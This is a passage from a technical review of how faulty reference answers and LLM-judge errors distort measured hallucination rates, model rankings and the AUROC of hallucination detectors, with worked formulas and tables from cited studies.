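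Directly telling GPT-4o to grade only by the reference answer and ignore outside knowledge, even if the two differed, helped more but did not close the gap. On NQ-Open, the gap fell from 37.3 to 22.5 points with random swaps, but only from 13.0 to 11.2 with plausible ones. Adding examples of swapped reference answers to the prompt reduced the gap slightly with random swaps and increased it with plausible ones.

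### Real reference errors are less absurd

Few real datasets contain reference answers as implausible as "126 University of California campuses". Plausible swaps are closer to the errors an evaluator will encounter, and the judges followed the false reference answer much more often in those cases. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, accepted 94.1% of false answers that matched the reference when the swap was plausible, compared with 45.3% when it was implausible.

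Even the plausible swaps leave out an important class of real errors. The researchers kept a replacement only if none of the thirteen judges endorsed it as correct, so that every swap would produce a conflict. Real reference errors often come from a widely copied web page or a common misconception, which the judge may also have learned. In that case, the judge has no reason to reject the reference answer. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often a judge would notice this kind of error.

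A judge can disregard other real faults more easily than any swap. An incomplete reference answer may not contradict the true answer at all, and an outdated one may differ from it only in a detail. Among the answers they used to develop their grader, Feng and colleagues found 26 such cases, in which the original dataset marked an answer as incorrect but their annotators judged it factually correct. Several judges that saw only the reference answers gave these 26 answers an average score between 0.29 and 0.34, where 1 means correct.

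These judges gave true answers more credit than GPT-4o did in the swap experiment, but still rejected most of them. The figures are not fully comparable because some scores were partial credit rather than clear acceptances, and the sample was only 26 answers. When the judges also had facts retrieved from Wikipedia, the average score rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Much of the difficulty was therefore a lack of information rather than an inability to weigh it, although the judges still did not fully recover the true labels with the retrieved facts.

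### Judging without a sound reference answer

A judge that overrides the reference answer is in much the same position as one that never had it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with those of expert human annotators when the judge had no reference answer, an unverified one it had written itself, or one written by a person. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed with the annotators only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves.

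A judge is least able to correct reference errors in hard benchmarks, where correction is most needed, because the questions are hard for the judge too. GPT-4o answers only 38.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while about 97% of the questions have no known fault. If it ignored SimpleQA's reference answers and graded from memory, it would cause far more grading errors than the faulty references do.

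Judges without reference answers also tend to give incorrect answers too much credit. They did so in a July 2026 experiment covering three languages, where adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Comparison with a sample of human labels showed that these reversals were mostly improvements. A persuasive explanation can make the problem worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weaker judges accepted more incorrect answers when they could see the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges were more selective and sometimes used the reasoning to reach a better verdict.

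The most damaging errors are the ones the judge shares with the model it is grading. If both learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the judge is likely to accept the model's wrong answer. This may be what happened when a GPT-3.5 judge accepted a wrong answer about who was the first chief minister of West Bengal, even though the reference answer was correct. If the dataset's annotators also relied on those pages, the reference answer, the model's answer and the judge's knowledge all agree, and nothing in the results shows that the judge accepted a wrong answer.

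Adding more judges is a weak safeguard against such errors. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that high agreement among language-model judges often comes from shared surface cues, such as formatting, rather than understanding. A shared false belief would also make judges agree. Outside question answering, *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' beliefs also affected their ratings of persuasive arguments. It attributes 88% of the cases in its error analysis to ratings inflated by those beliefs.

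A small set of human-checked labels can correct for a judge's biases. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, any such correction still needs at least half as many human-checked labels as evaluating without the judge. This condition often holds for a newly released model, which may be better than any available judge.

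### Follow the reference answer or report a conflict?

The paper on the swap experiment argues that a judge should grade by the reference answer whether or not it fits what the judge learned in training. One reason to agree is that this makes labels easier to reproduce. If every judge follows the reference answers, replacing one judge with another changes few labels, and anyone who finds a wrong reference answer can correct it and grade again. When a judge overrides a reference answer, the label depends on what that particular model knows, and readers can't tell from a table of results that this happened.

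When the judge follows the reference answer, an evaluator can also use facts that the judge could not have learned. If a new person takes office after the judge's training ends, a judge that relies on memory may reject that person's name even though the dataset is up to date. The same applies to *RUMBA*'s questions about individual users.

When a judge follows the reference answer, its labels repeat every error in the dataset. This problem grows as judges get better at following instructions. When the reference answers in NQ-Open were swapped for plausible wrong ones, GPT-5 gave the wrong factual label to 97.0% of the true answers and 99.6% of the false answers that matched the swapped reference.

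An evaluator could instead let the judge report a conflict through a third verdict such as "cannot judge", but this creates a new bias. In four earlier graders that Feng and colleagues tested, 79% to 89% of the answers given this verdict were correct. Excluding them leaves too high a share of wrong answers, which raises the measured hallucination rate.

The judge can avoid this problem by still grading against the reference answer and using a second field to flag a reference answer that seems wrong. Feng and colleagues' grader also records separately how an answer relates to the reference answers and what retrieved evidence and the judge's own knowledge indicate, but it then combines these judgements into one score.

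With the invented figures from the beginning of this section, the judge would raise a warning on about 6% of the questions. Three quarters of these warnings would be false alarms, but a person who checked them all would find half of the dataset's wrong reference answers, and no label would change because of a warning alone. The other wrong reference answers would remain because the judge lacks the true answers to those questions.

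## How far do label errors move a measured hallucination rate?

The effect of false rejections and false acceptances on a model's measured hallucination rate depends on how many correct and wrong answers the model gives. With the same dataset and judge, these errors can nearly double the measured rate of an accurate model and leave that of a poor one almost unchanged.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

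Let h be a model's true hallucination rate, the share of its attempted answers that are factually wrong, and let m be the rate calculated from the labels. The judge labels a wrong answer "incorrect" with probability 1 − β and a correct answer "incorrect" with probability α, so

m = h(1 − β) + (1 − h)α

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relation for accuracy instead of hallucination. Rearranging it gives a straight line:

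m = α + (1 − α − β)h

The line starts at α for a model that never hallucinates and rises by less than one point for each point of true hallucination.

Reference errors and judge errors both contribute to α. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, j the judge's false-rejection rate when the reference answer is sound, and o the chance that the judge overrules a wrong reference answer and accepts the true one. Then

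α = (1 − e)j + e(1 − o)

For an invented example, take e = 3%, j = 2% and o = 30%. The first figure is close to OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA, and the last is roughly how much credit Feng and colleagues' reference-only judges gave to true answers that the dataset had marked wrong. This gives

α = 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 4.0%

with about half of the total from each source. For β, take 1.3%, which is the result if the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers when the reference is sound and 10% when it is not. The table applies these rates to models of different quality.

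| True hallucination rate (%) | Measured rate (%) | Difference (points) | Share of recorded hallucinations that are correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | +4.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5.0 | +4.0 | 80 |
| 5 | 8.8 | +3.8 | 44 |
| 20 | 23.0 | +3.0 | 14 |
| 50 | 51.4 | +1.4 | 4 |
| 90 | 89.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The same label errors matter most for the best models. They account for nearly half of the recorded hallucinations when a model's true rate is 5%, but an evaluator could ignore them for a model that is wrong half the time.

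The two kinds of error cancel where h = α/(α + β), which is 76% in this example. The measured hallucination rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a more lenient judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. For that judge, the errors cancel at a true hallucination rate of 25%.

A judge can therefore give nearly the right rate for one group of models and a badly wrong rate for another. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5-mini with the factual prompt came within one percentage point of the human rate of 44.6%, because its errors (α = 11.6%, β = 16.5%) cancel out when the true rate is 41%. With the same error rates, a model with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 15.2%.

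### What the formulas assume

The equation for m holds for any model if α and β are the judge's error rates on that model's answers. An evaluator who uses the same rates for several models has to assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on its length, its style or the model that wrote it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against this assumption for judges of AI agents, because a judge's error rates can change with the record of actions it reads.

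The equation for α adds the assumptions that j and o are each constant across the questions they apply to, and that wrong reference answers are as common among the questions the model answers correctly as in the whole dataset.

This last assumption probably fails for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, because selecting questions that models fail also tends to select questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose a model knows the true answer to 40% of all questions but to 90% of those with wrong reference answers. With e = 3%, wrong references then affect 0.03 × 0.90 / 0.40 = 6.75% of its correct answers, more than twice their share of the dataset.

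The equations also leave out abstentions. They describe the rate among attempted questions, and assume that the judge recognises every attempt as one.

### Bad references among the failures

In the example, even a perfect model would have a measured hallucination rate of 4.0%, so no truthful model could be expected to score above 96%. The human annotator who rechecked a sample of SimpleQA for OpenAI came close to this limit, with a mismatch rate of 5.6%, although only 1.3% of the answers were clear mistakes by the annotator. The example's invented rates would turn a true rate of 1.3% into a measured 5.3%. This is close to the observed 5.6%, which is unsurprising because e and j are close to the values found in that check.

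As a model improves, wrong reference answers cause a larger share of its recorded hallucinations, because it makes fewer real errors while the number of faulty questions stays the same. With the example's rates, the 3% of questions with wrong reference answers produce 5% of the recorded hallucinations when the true hallucination rate is 50%, and 24% when it is 5%.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, they attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or its grader and the other four to the model. On one of these benchmarks, UGPhysics, 18 of 22 failures were due to a faulty question or reference answer.

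These percentages should not be applied to factual question answering, where a reference is usually a name or a date rather than the result of a derivation. Two of the three benchmarks also used rule-based graders, which often failed to recognise equivalent formulas. *CMT-Benchmark*, a test of condensed-matter theory, better isolates the effect of faulty questions and references, because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same language-model judge before and after the corrections. They corrected 29 of the 49, sometimes only by stating a missing assumption. GPT-5.6-Sol's measured error rate fell by about two thirds, from 39.0% to 12.8%.

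Checking only the questions a model failed can make its corrected score too high, because questions where it matched a wrong reference answer stay in the test. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reduced the set from 202 questions to 116, and GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had received no credit for the 86 excluded questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. The corrected score describes the remaining questions and cannot be read as the score the model deserved on all 202.

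Label noise explains many, but not all, of the remaining failures on old benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 benchmarks on which models had nearly stopped improving. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models had missed, then corrected or removed the faulty ones. On most of the benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the failures. They removed 86 of 250 questions from HotpotQA and 66 of 250 from a later version of SQuAD, largely because the questions were too open-ended to list every acceptable answer.

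On most of the cleaned tests, however, no leading model answered every question correctly. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models got it wrong. An evaluator who dismissed the last few percent of errors as label noise would have missed real failures like this one.

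### How a model can gain from a wrong reference answer

A model can score above the ceiling if it gives the same wrong answers as the dataset's references. This can happen through contamination, when a benchmark's questions and reference answers are in the model's training data. The table compares two invented models on the dataset with 3% wrong references. Both answer the other 97% of questions correctly.

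| Model's answer where the reference is wrong | True hallucination rate (%) | Measured rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 0 | 4.0 |
| The stored wrong answer, which the judge always accepts | 3 | 1.9 |
| The stored wrong answer, which the judge accepts 71% of the time | 3 | 2.8 |

The 71% in the last row is GPT-4o's acceptance rate for plausible false answers in the swap experiment. In either case, the model that memorised the errors gets a lower measured rate than the perfect model, so a measured rate well below a carefully estimated α is a reason to check for contamination.

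The research organisation Epoch AI suspects Qwen3-Max-Instruct of contamination on the factual benchmark SimpleQA Verified, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* leaderboard page (2026). Memorising the reference answers would raise a model's score mostly on questions where those answers are correct, but it would also earn the model credit for false statements where they are wrong.

### When label errors change a ranking

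If two models A and B have the same α and β, the difference between their measured rates is

m_A − m_B = (1 − α − β)(h_A − h_B)

The factor is 0.947 in the example, so measured differences between models shrink by about 5% and their order stays the same. Relative improvements shrink much more. If a model's true rate falls from 10% to 5%, its measured rate falls from 13.5% to 8.8%, a reduction of 35% instead of 50%.

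Uniform label errors preserve the ranking of models only for rates among attempted questions. Suppose that one model answers every question and gets 3% wrong, while a second answers half of them and gets 8% of those wrong, or 4% of all questions. The first model has the lower true rate by either measure. But over all questions, the first model's measured rate is 6.9% and the second's is 5.8%, because the first gives about twice as many correct answers that the judge can wrongly reject. Among attempted questions, the measured rates are 6.9% and 11.6%, so the ranking is correct.

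If α differs between models, the ranking can change even when both models answer every question. A model with a true rate of 5% and an α of 8% has a measured rate of 12.5%, while a worse model with a true rate of 8% and an α of 4% has a measured rate of 11.6%. A small difference in how two models phrase their answers could produce such a gap in α, as happened in 2023 when exact match penalised chat models for answering in sentences.

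Valjakka and colleagues' error counts show how much α can vary. Each cell gives the measured hallucination rate, followed by α in brackets where a judge supplied the labels.

| Source of labels | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3 (68) | 81.0 (66) | 99.0 (98) |
| GPT-5-mini, factual prompt | 34.7 (6) | 42.7 (9) | 53.7 (22) |
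| Qwen2.5-7B, factual prompt | 32.7 (10) | 47.0 (25) | 45.0 (23) |

Mistral-7B wrote longer answers, which probably explains much of its disadvantage with the first two judges. The faithfulness prompt, which raised its rate from 51% to 99%, also distorted the gaps between models, shrinking the one between Gemma and Llama from 6.7 points to 1.7 and nearly tripling the one between Llama and Mistral. Even with the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 22% of Mistral's correct answers but only 6% of Gemma's.

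Qwen2.5-7B ranked Llama and Mistral in the wrong order, although it was not judging its own answers. This happened mainly because it accepted 34% of Mistral's wrong answers, compared with 26% of Llama's. Its false-rejection rates for the two were similar. The measured difference is only two points on 300 questions, so another sample might well give the correct order, but Mistral is more than six points behind under the human labels.

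Notation can matter as much as length. The grader for PHYBench, one of Ansari and colleagues' benchmarks, compared the form of two formulas. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. With this grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After the corrections, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol first. The corrected test excludes 13 questions, which may favour GPT-5.6-Sol because Ansari and colleagues had looked for faults among the questions it failed. That could explain its 0.3-point lead over Gemini, but is unlikely to explain how it closed a 20-point gap.

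Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judge quality by the slope of the line, 1 − α − β, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts do not depend on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad examination for language models. On the biology questions, J for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With a slope of 0.09, the measured hallucination rate would rise by only nine percentage points if the true rate went from 0% to 100%.

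In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the same judge's raw labels showed a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction. These judges were much less accurate than the better ones in Valjakka and colleagues' study, where GPT-5.4 with the factual prompt had a J of 0.73. Fiedler's results therefore show that a poor judge can reverse a ranking, but they provide little evidence of how often a good one would.

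### Judges that favour similar models

Label errors also differ between models when the judge relies on its own knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the extreme case, in which a judge's own answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the answer key. The judge then accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Across 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance.

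Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it could not mark a right answer correct if it had got the question wrong itself. With such a judge, a perfect model's score would equal the judge's own accuracy.

A judge that usually follows the reference answer leaves much less room for this bias, but some remains wherever the judge overrules the dataset. A model that shares the judge's mistakes gets more wrong answers accepted, while a model more accurate than the judge does not benefit from o on the questions where only the model is right. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies, so choosing a judge from another developer does not remove the problem.

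### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues used the same judge to grade 13 models on both SimpleQA and their cleaned version of it. The table lists the F-scores. Those for the original SimpleQA were calculated from the published changes.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 | +1.9 |
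| GPT-4.1 | 40.9 | 39.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23.5 | 24.6 | +1.1 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 13.7 | 14.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.5 | 11.1 | −0.4 |

The average score fell by 0.3 points. The only statistically significant changes were falls for GPT-4o and the two Claude models and a rise for o4-mini. If better labels were the only change, scores should have risen, and by more for accurate models, because they give more correct answers that wrong labels could mark as incorrect.

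Selecting harder questions explains this pattern better than correcting labels does. GPT-4o and two later Claude models had the largest losses. Wrong answers from three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guided the selection, and the later Claude models may share some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gaps in knowledge. The order changed in two places, as DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. Both overtaken models were Claude models, which the selection may have put at a disadvantage, so neither change is good evidence that label errors had distorted the original ranking.

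The effect of cleaning can be isolated only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Haas and colleagues report its score after every step. It scored 54.0 on the 1,218 questions left before they dealt with conflicting sources. Removing the 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions raised the score to 56.5, and accepting ranges for numbers raised it to 58.4, a total gain of 4.4 points. The final selection for difficulty then lowered it by 2.8 points, to 55.6.

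If Gemini's F-score again stands for its share of correct answers, these scores imply that it received credit for about 52 of the 145 removed questions, or 36%, compared with 56.5% of those that stayed. The removed questions made up 12% of the set but 17% of Gemini's recorded errors. Wrong labels need not explain the whole difference, because some of the removed questions may have been harder, since a fact on which sources conflict is also difficult to learn.

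A four-point rise is modest for a model that still gets more than 40% of the questions wrong. It would matter more for models with search tools, which Haas and colleagues found to be nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified, because a few remaining faults in the benchmark could account for most of their recorded errors.

### Current leaderboards and their scores

Epoch AI's score on SimpleQA Verified is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Until August 2026, Epoch gave models the questions without further instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch then added an instruction to guess, and the average share of refusals among the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes the models easier to compare because they now give nearly all the answers they know, and any of these can be falsely rejected. The share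 of incorrect answers is also now almost exactly 100% minus the score. Epoch's page describes the questions, the prompt and the judge but does not give an error rate for the labels.

Other evaluations subtract incorrect answers from correct ones. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations* (2026), a web page summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats this net score as the main metric on three factual benchmarks. On its internal set of hard questions, the model was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% incorrect and a net score of 33.1. Label errors count double here, since a false rejection removes a point and adds a penalty. With the invented error rates, a perfect model that answered everything would have a net score of 92.

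Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in several professional fields, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The original index gave one point for a correct answer, minus one for an incorrect answer and zero for an abstention (Artificial Analysis, 2025). If v1.1 uses the same scoring, false rejections on one question in a hundred would be enough to produce the two-point gap between the Claude models, provided that only one of them was affected.

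The same 2025 definitions include a hallucination rate that divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate is very sensitive to false rejections in good models. Suppose that a model answers 90% of the questions, all correctly, and declines the other 10%, so its true rate is zero. With an α of 4.0%, correct answers to 3.6% of the questions are labeled incorrect, and the measured hallucination rate is 3.6 / (3.6 + 10), or about 27%.

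## What do label errors do to tests of hallucination detectors?

A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, which should be higher when the answer is false. It works without a reference answer, so a developer can use it on questions that no dataset contains. But to test it, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they usually rely on the same kind of labels used to calculate hallucination rates. They also train many detectors on such labels. A detector can therefore learn a systematic label error in training and then get a better test result by reproducing it.

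*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) divides detectors that estimate a model's uncertainty into three groups. Single-sample detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of one answer. Multiple-sample detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. One of these, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, so two wordings of the same answer count as agreement. Learned detectors, often called probes, are small classifiers that predict the correctness label from the model's internal activations.

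Most tests report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a false and a correct answer, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

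### Label errors unrelated to the score

In the simplest case, the label errors are unrelated to the detector. Correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects then have the same distribution of detector scores as other correct answers, and false answers that it wrongly accepts have the same distribution as other false answers.

Let a be the share of correct answers among those labelled hallucinated, and b the share of false answers among those labelled correct. These differ from α and β, which are shares of the truly correct and truly false answers. Let A be the true AUROC. An evaluator who relies on the labels compares a random answer labelled hallucinated with a random answer labelled correct:

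- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are right, and the detector ranks the pair as the labels require with probability A.
- With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and this probability is 1 − A.
- Otherwise one label is wrong. Both answers are then correct or both are false, so the probability is ½.

Adding the cases together gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

Santilli and colleagues derive the same result in a longer form. The table shows this result applied to a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 and to a perfect detector, using the invented error rates from the previous section (α = 4.0%, β = 1.3%).

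| True hallucination rate of the model (%) | a (%) | b (%) | Measured AUROC if the true one is 0.90 | Measured AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The same detector appears to get worse as the model it monitors gets better, although only the labels have changed. A researcher comparing the second and fourth rows might conclude that strong models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

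Errors of this kind do not change the expected ranking of detectors as long as a + b is below 1, but they bias the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli and colleagues' own derivation shows this bias, although they call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case. The ranking also becomes harder to establish because the gaps between detectors shrink. With a at 44%, a true lead of four points becomes a measured lead of about two, which a small test set may not reveal.

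### When the errors and the score share a cause

Label errors can also depend on something that affects the detector's score, and answer length is the best-studied example. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 are correct and 20 are false, and half of each group is long and half short. Length is therefore unrelated to correctness, and a detector that simply scores long answers higher has a true AUROC of 0.5.

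Now suppose the labelling method labels every false answer hallucinated, but also every long correct one. Of the 60 answers it labels hallucinated, 50 are long, and all 40 it labels correct are short. The length detector's measured AUROC is 0.92. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 whose scores do not depend on length would have a measured AUROC of only 0.63 on the same labels.

Real detector scores and correctness labels often both depend on answer length. A common single-sample score is the negative of the answer's probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 30-token answer 0.04, so the longer answer looks far more uncertain. Labels based on ROUGE-L also penalise long answers.

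Santilli and colleagues prove that label errors related to a detector's score can change how detectors rank, because the distortion differs between detectors. They also state that the measured AUROC exceeds the true one whenever the labels tend to reject answers the detector scores as uncertain. But they show only that it exceeds the value from the formula above, which is lower than the true AUROC. The measured AUROC exceeds the true one only if the errors are related strongly enough to the score.

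The study tested eight detectors on four 7-billion-parameter models and four datasets, changing only the labelling method. It compared seven methods: three based on word overlap, two on the similarity of numerical text representations, and two on language models. The language-model methods were AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether one text supports another, and Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model prompted to judge the answers. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Using answer length alone to detect hallucinations was competitive with real detectors under most of the overlap and similarity labels, but came last under both kinds of language-model label.

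The rank correlations with answer length fit this explanation. For ROUGE-L labels with a threshold of 0.3, the correlation was −0.6, so longer answers were more likely to count as wrong. For the judge's labels, it was about zero. The correlation between whole-answer probability and length had a magnitude of 0.9.

The probes give the clearest evidence that bad labels also affect training. The scores of probes trained on ROUGE-L labels had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with length, while those of probes trained on the judge's labels had none. The ROUGE-L probes had apparently learned to predict length, which works well if the test labels also come from ROUGE-L.

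Santilli and colleagues recommend using an LLM judge where possible. Four people rated each of 450 answers, and the judge's agreement with them (κ of 0.80 to 0.85) was about as high as their agreement with one another (0.83 to 0.86). But the raters were told to rely on the reference answer rather than their own knowledge, so this comparison could not reveal errors in the reference answers.

The recommendation also depends on the judge's prompt. Those raters could accept extra detail, but a judge that applies reference faithfulness penalises longer answers much as ROUGE-L does. Valjakka and colleagues showed this in a test with shortened answers.

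### Results that changed with the labels

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L labels with those of a GPT-4o-mini judge across six detectors, two small models and three datasets. AUROC was lower with the judge's labels in 28 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, including the largest drop.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
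|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Effective number of dimensions in the internal activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of the activations across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | Average improbability of the tokens in one answer | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Variation across several answers, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
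| LogDet | Spread of the activations within one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The largest drop reported in the paper's abstract, 45.9%, is for perplexity. This is the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower, judge-based score. Divided by the ROUGE-based score, the drop is 31%. Both percentages are measured from zero, although a useless detector scores 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.352 above chance with ROUGE-L labels and 0.084 above chance with the judge's labels, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy also moved from fourth place to first in the ranking.

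Length probably explains much of the fall for Eigenscore and eRank, whose scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 with answer length. It does not easily explain the fall for perplexity. For Mistral-7B, perplexity tended to be lower for longer answers, so labels that penalise length should have made this detector look worse. Some other property of the answers may have affected both the labels and the score.

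Eight of the AUROC values rose instead. For the Llama model, the average AUROC of length-normalised entropy rose from 0.547 to 0.617. The formula for unrelated errors predicts this rise when cleaner labels replace noisy ones, so ROUGE-L seems to have overstated the AUROC of some detectors and understated that of others.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. On NQ-Open, the AUROC based on ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. Repetition lowers every answer's word-overlap score, so probably only the shortest answers kept the label "correct", and the test increasingly measured answer length.

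Even with the judge's labels, answer length remained competitive with the detectors when the models were given five example answers to imitate. For Mistral, the average length of several answers reached an AUROC of 0.713, below semantic entropy (0.732) but above the other detectors in that comparison. For Llama, the variation in length reached 0.751, just above Eigenscore (0.747), while perplexity scored highest at 0.784.

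This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last when a judge labeled the answers. The prompts may account for the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which left less room for length to vary. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the examples encouraged very short answers, and the models followed this style more reliably when they were right. The judge also labeled refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal usually takes a sentence, while a correct answer may be a single name.

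Length may therefore be a real sign of error in some settings. When the researchers asked for longer answers to the same questions, the judge accepted 60.4% of them, down from 69.7%, which they interpret as evidence that length contributes to hallucination. But judges wrongly reject long answers more often than short ones, so labeling errors could explain part of the drop.

### Detectors that resemble the judge

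Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detector is likely to inflate the detector's result, because the judge and the detector will make some of the same mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment how large this effect can be.

Chen and colleagues' dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that models wrote from supplied documents. The labels record whether an answer is faithful to those documents, not whether it matches a short reference answer, but faulty labels affect a test in a similar way. Up to six people labelled each answer. Chen and colleagues then made four noisy versions of the labels. One came from a language-model judge, which agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers. They set the noise in the other three at 15%. They made two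 of these by replacing some final labels with those of dissenting annotators, following particular annotators in one and picking dissenting labels at random in the other. They made the last by flipping labels at random.

The table gives each detector's F1 score for finding unfaithful answers, which combines precision and recall. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against other answers from a model. The next two are judges built from the prompt that produced the judge-written labels, one with added examples and the other with automatically improved wording. The last is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on human labels.

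| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge with examples | Judge with improved prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Written by a judge | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Random dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

The four detectors score within three points of one another when tested against the human labels. The two judge-based detectors lead by 15 points or more when the judge's labels are used instead, and a reader would think the task was nearly solved. Randomly flipping labels lowers every detector's result, as expected of errors that are unrelated to the detector's score.

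Noisy training labels did much less damage than noisy test labels. The fine-tuned model's F1 on the human test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the noise. Chen and colleagues claim in their introduction that realistic noise, which depends on the answer, significantly hinders detection, unlike random noise. In their results, however, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of noise in training labels.

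### What happens when evaluators discard disputed answers

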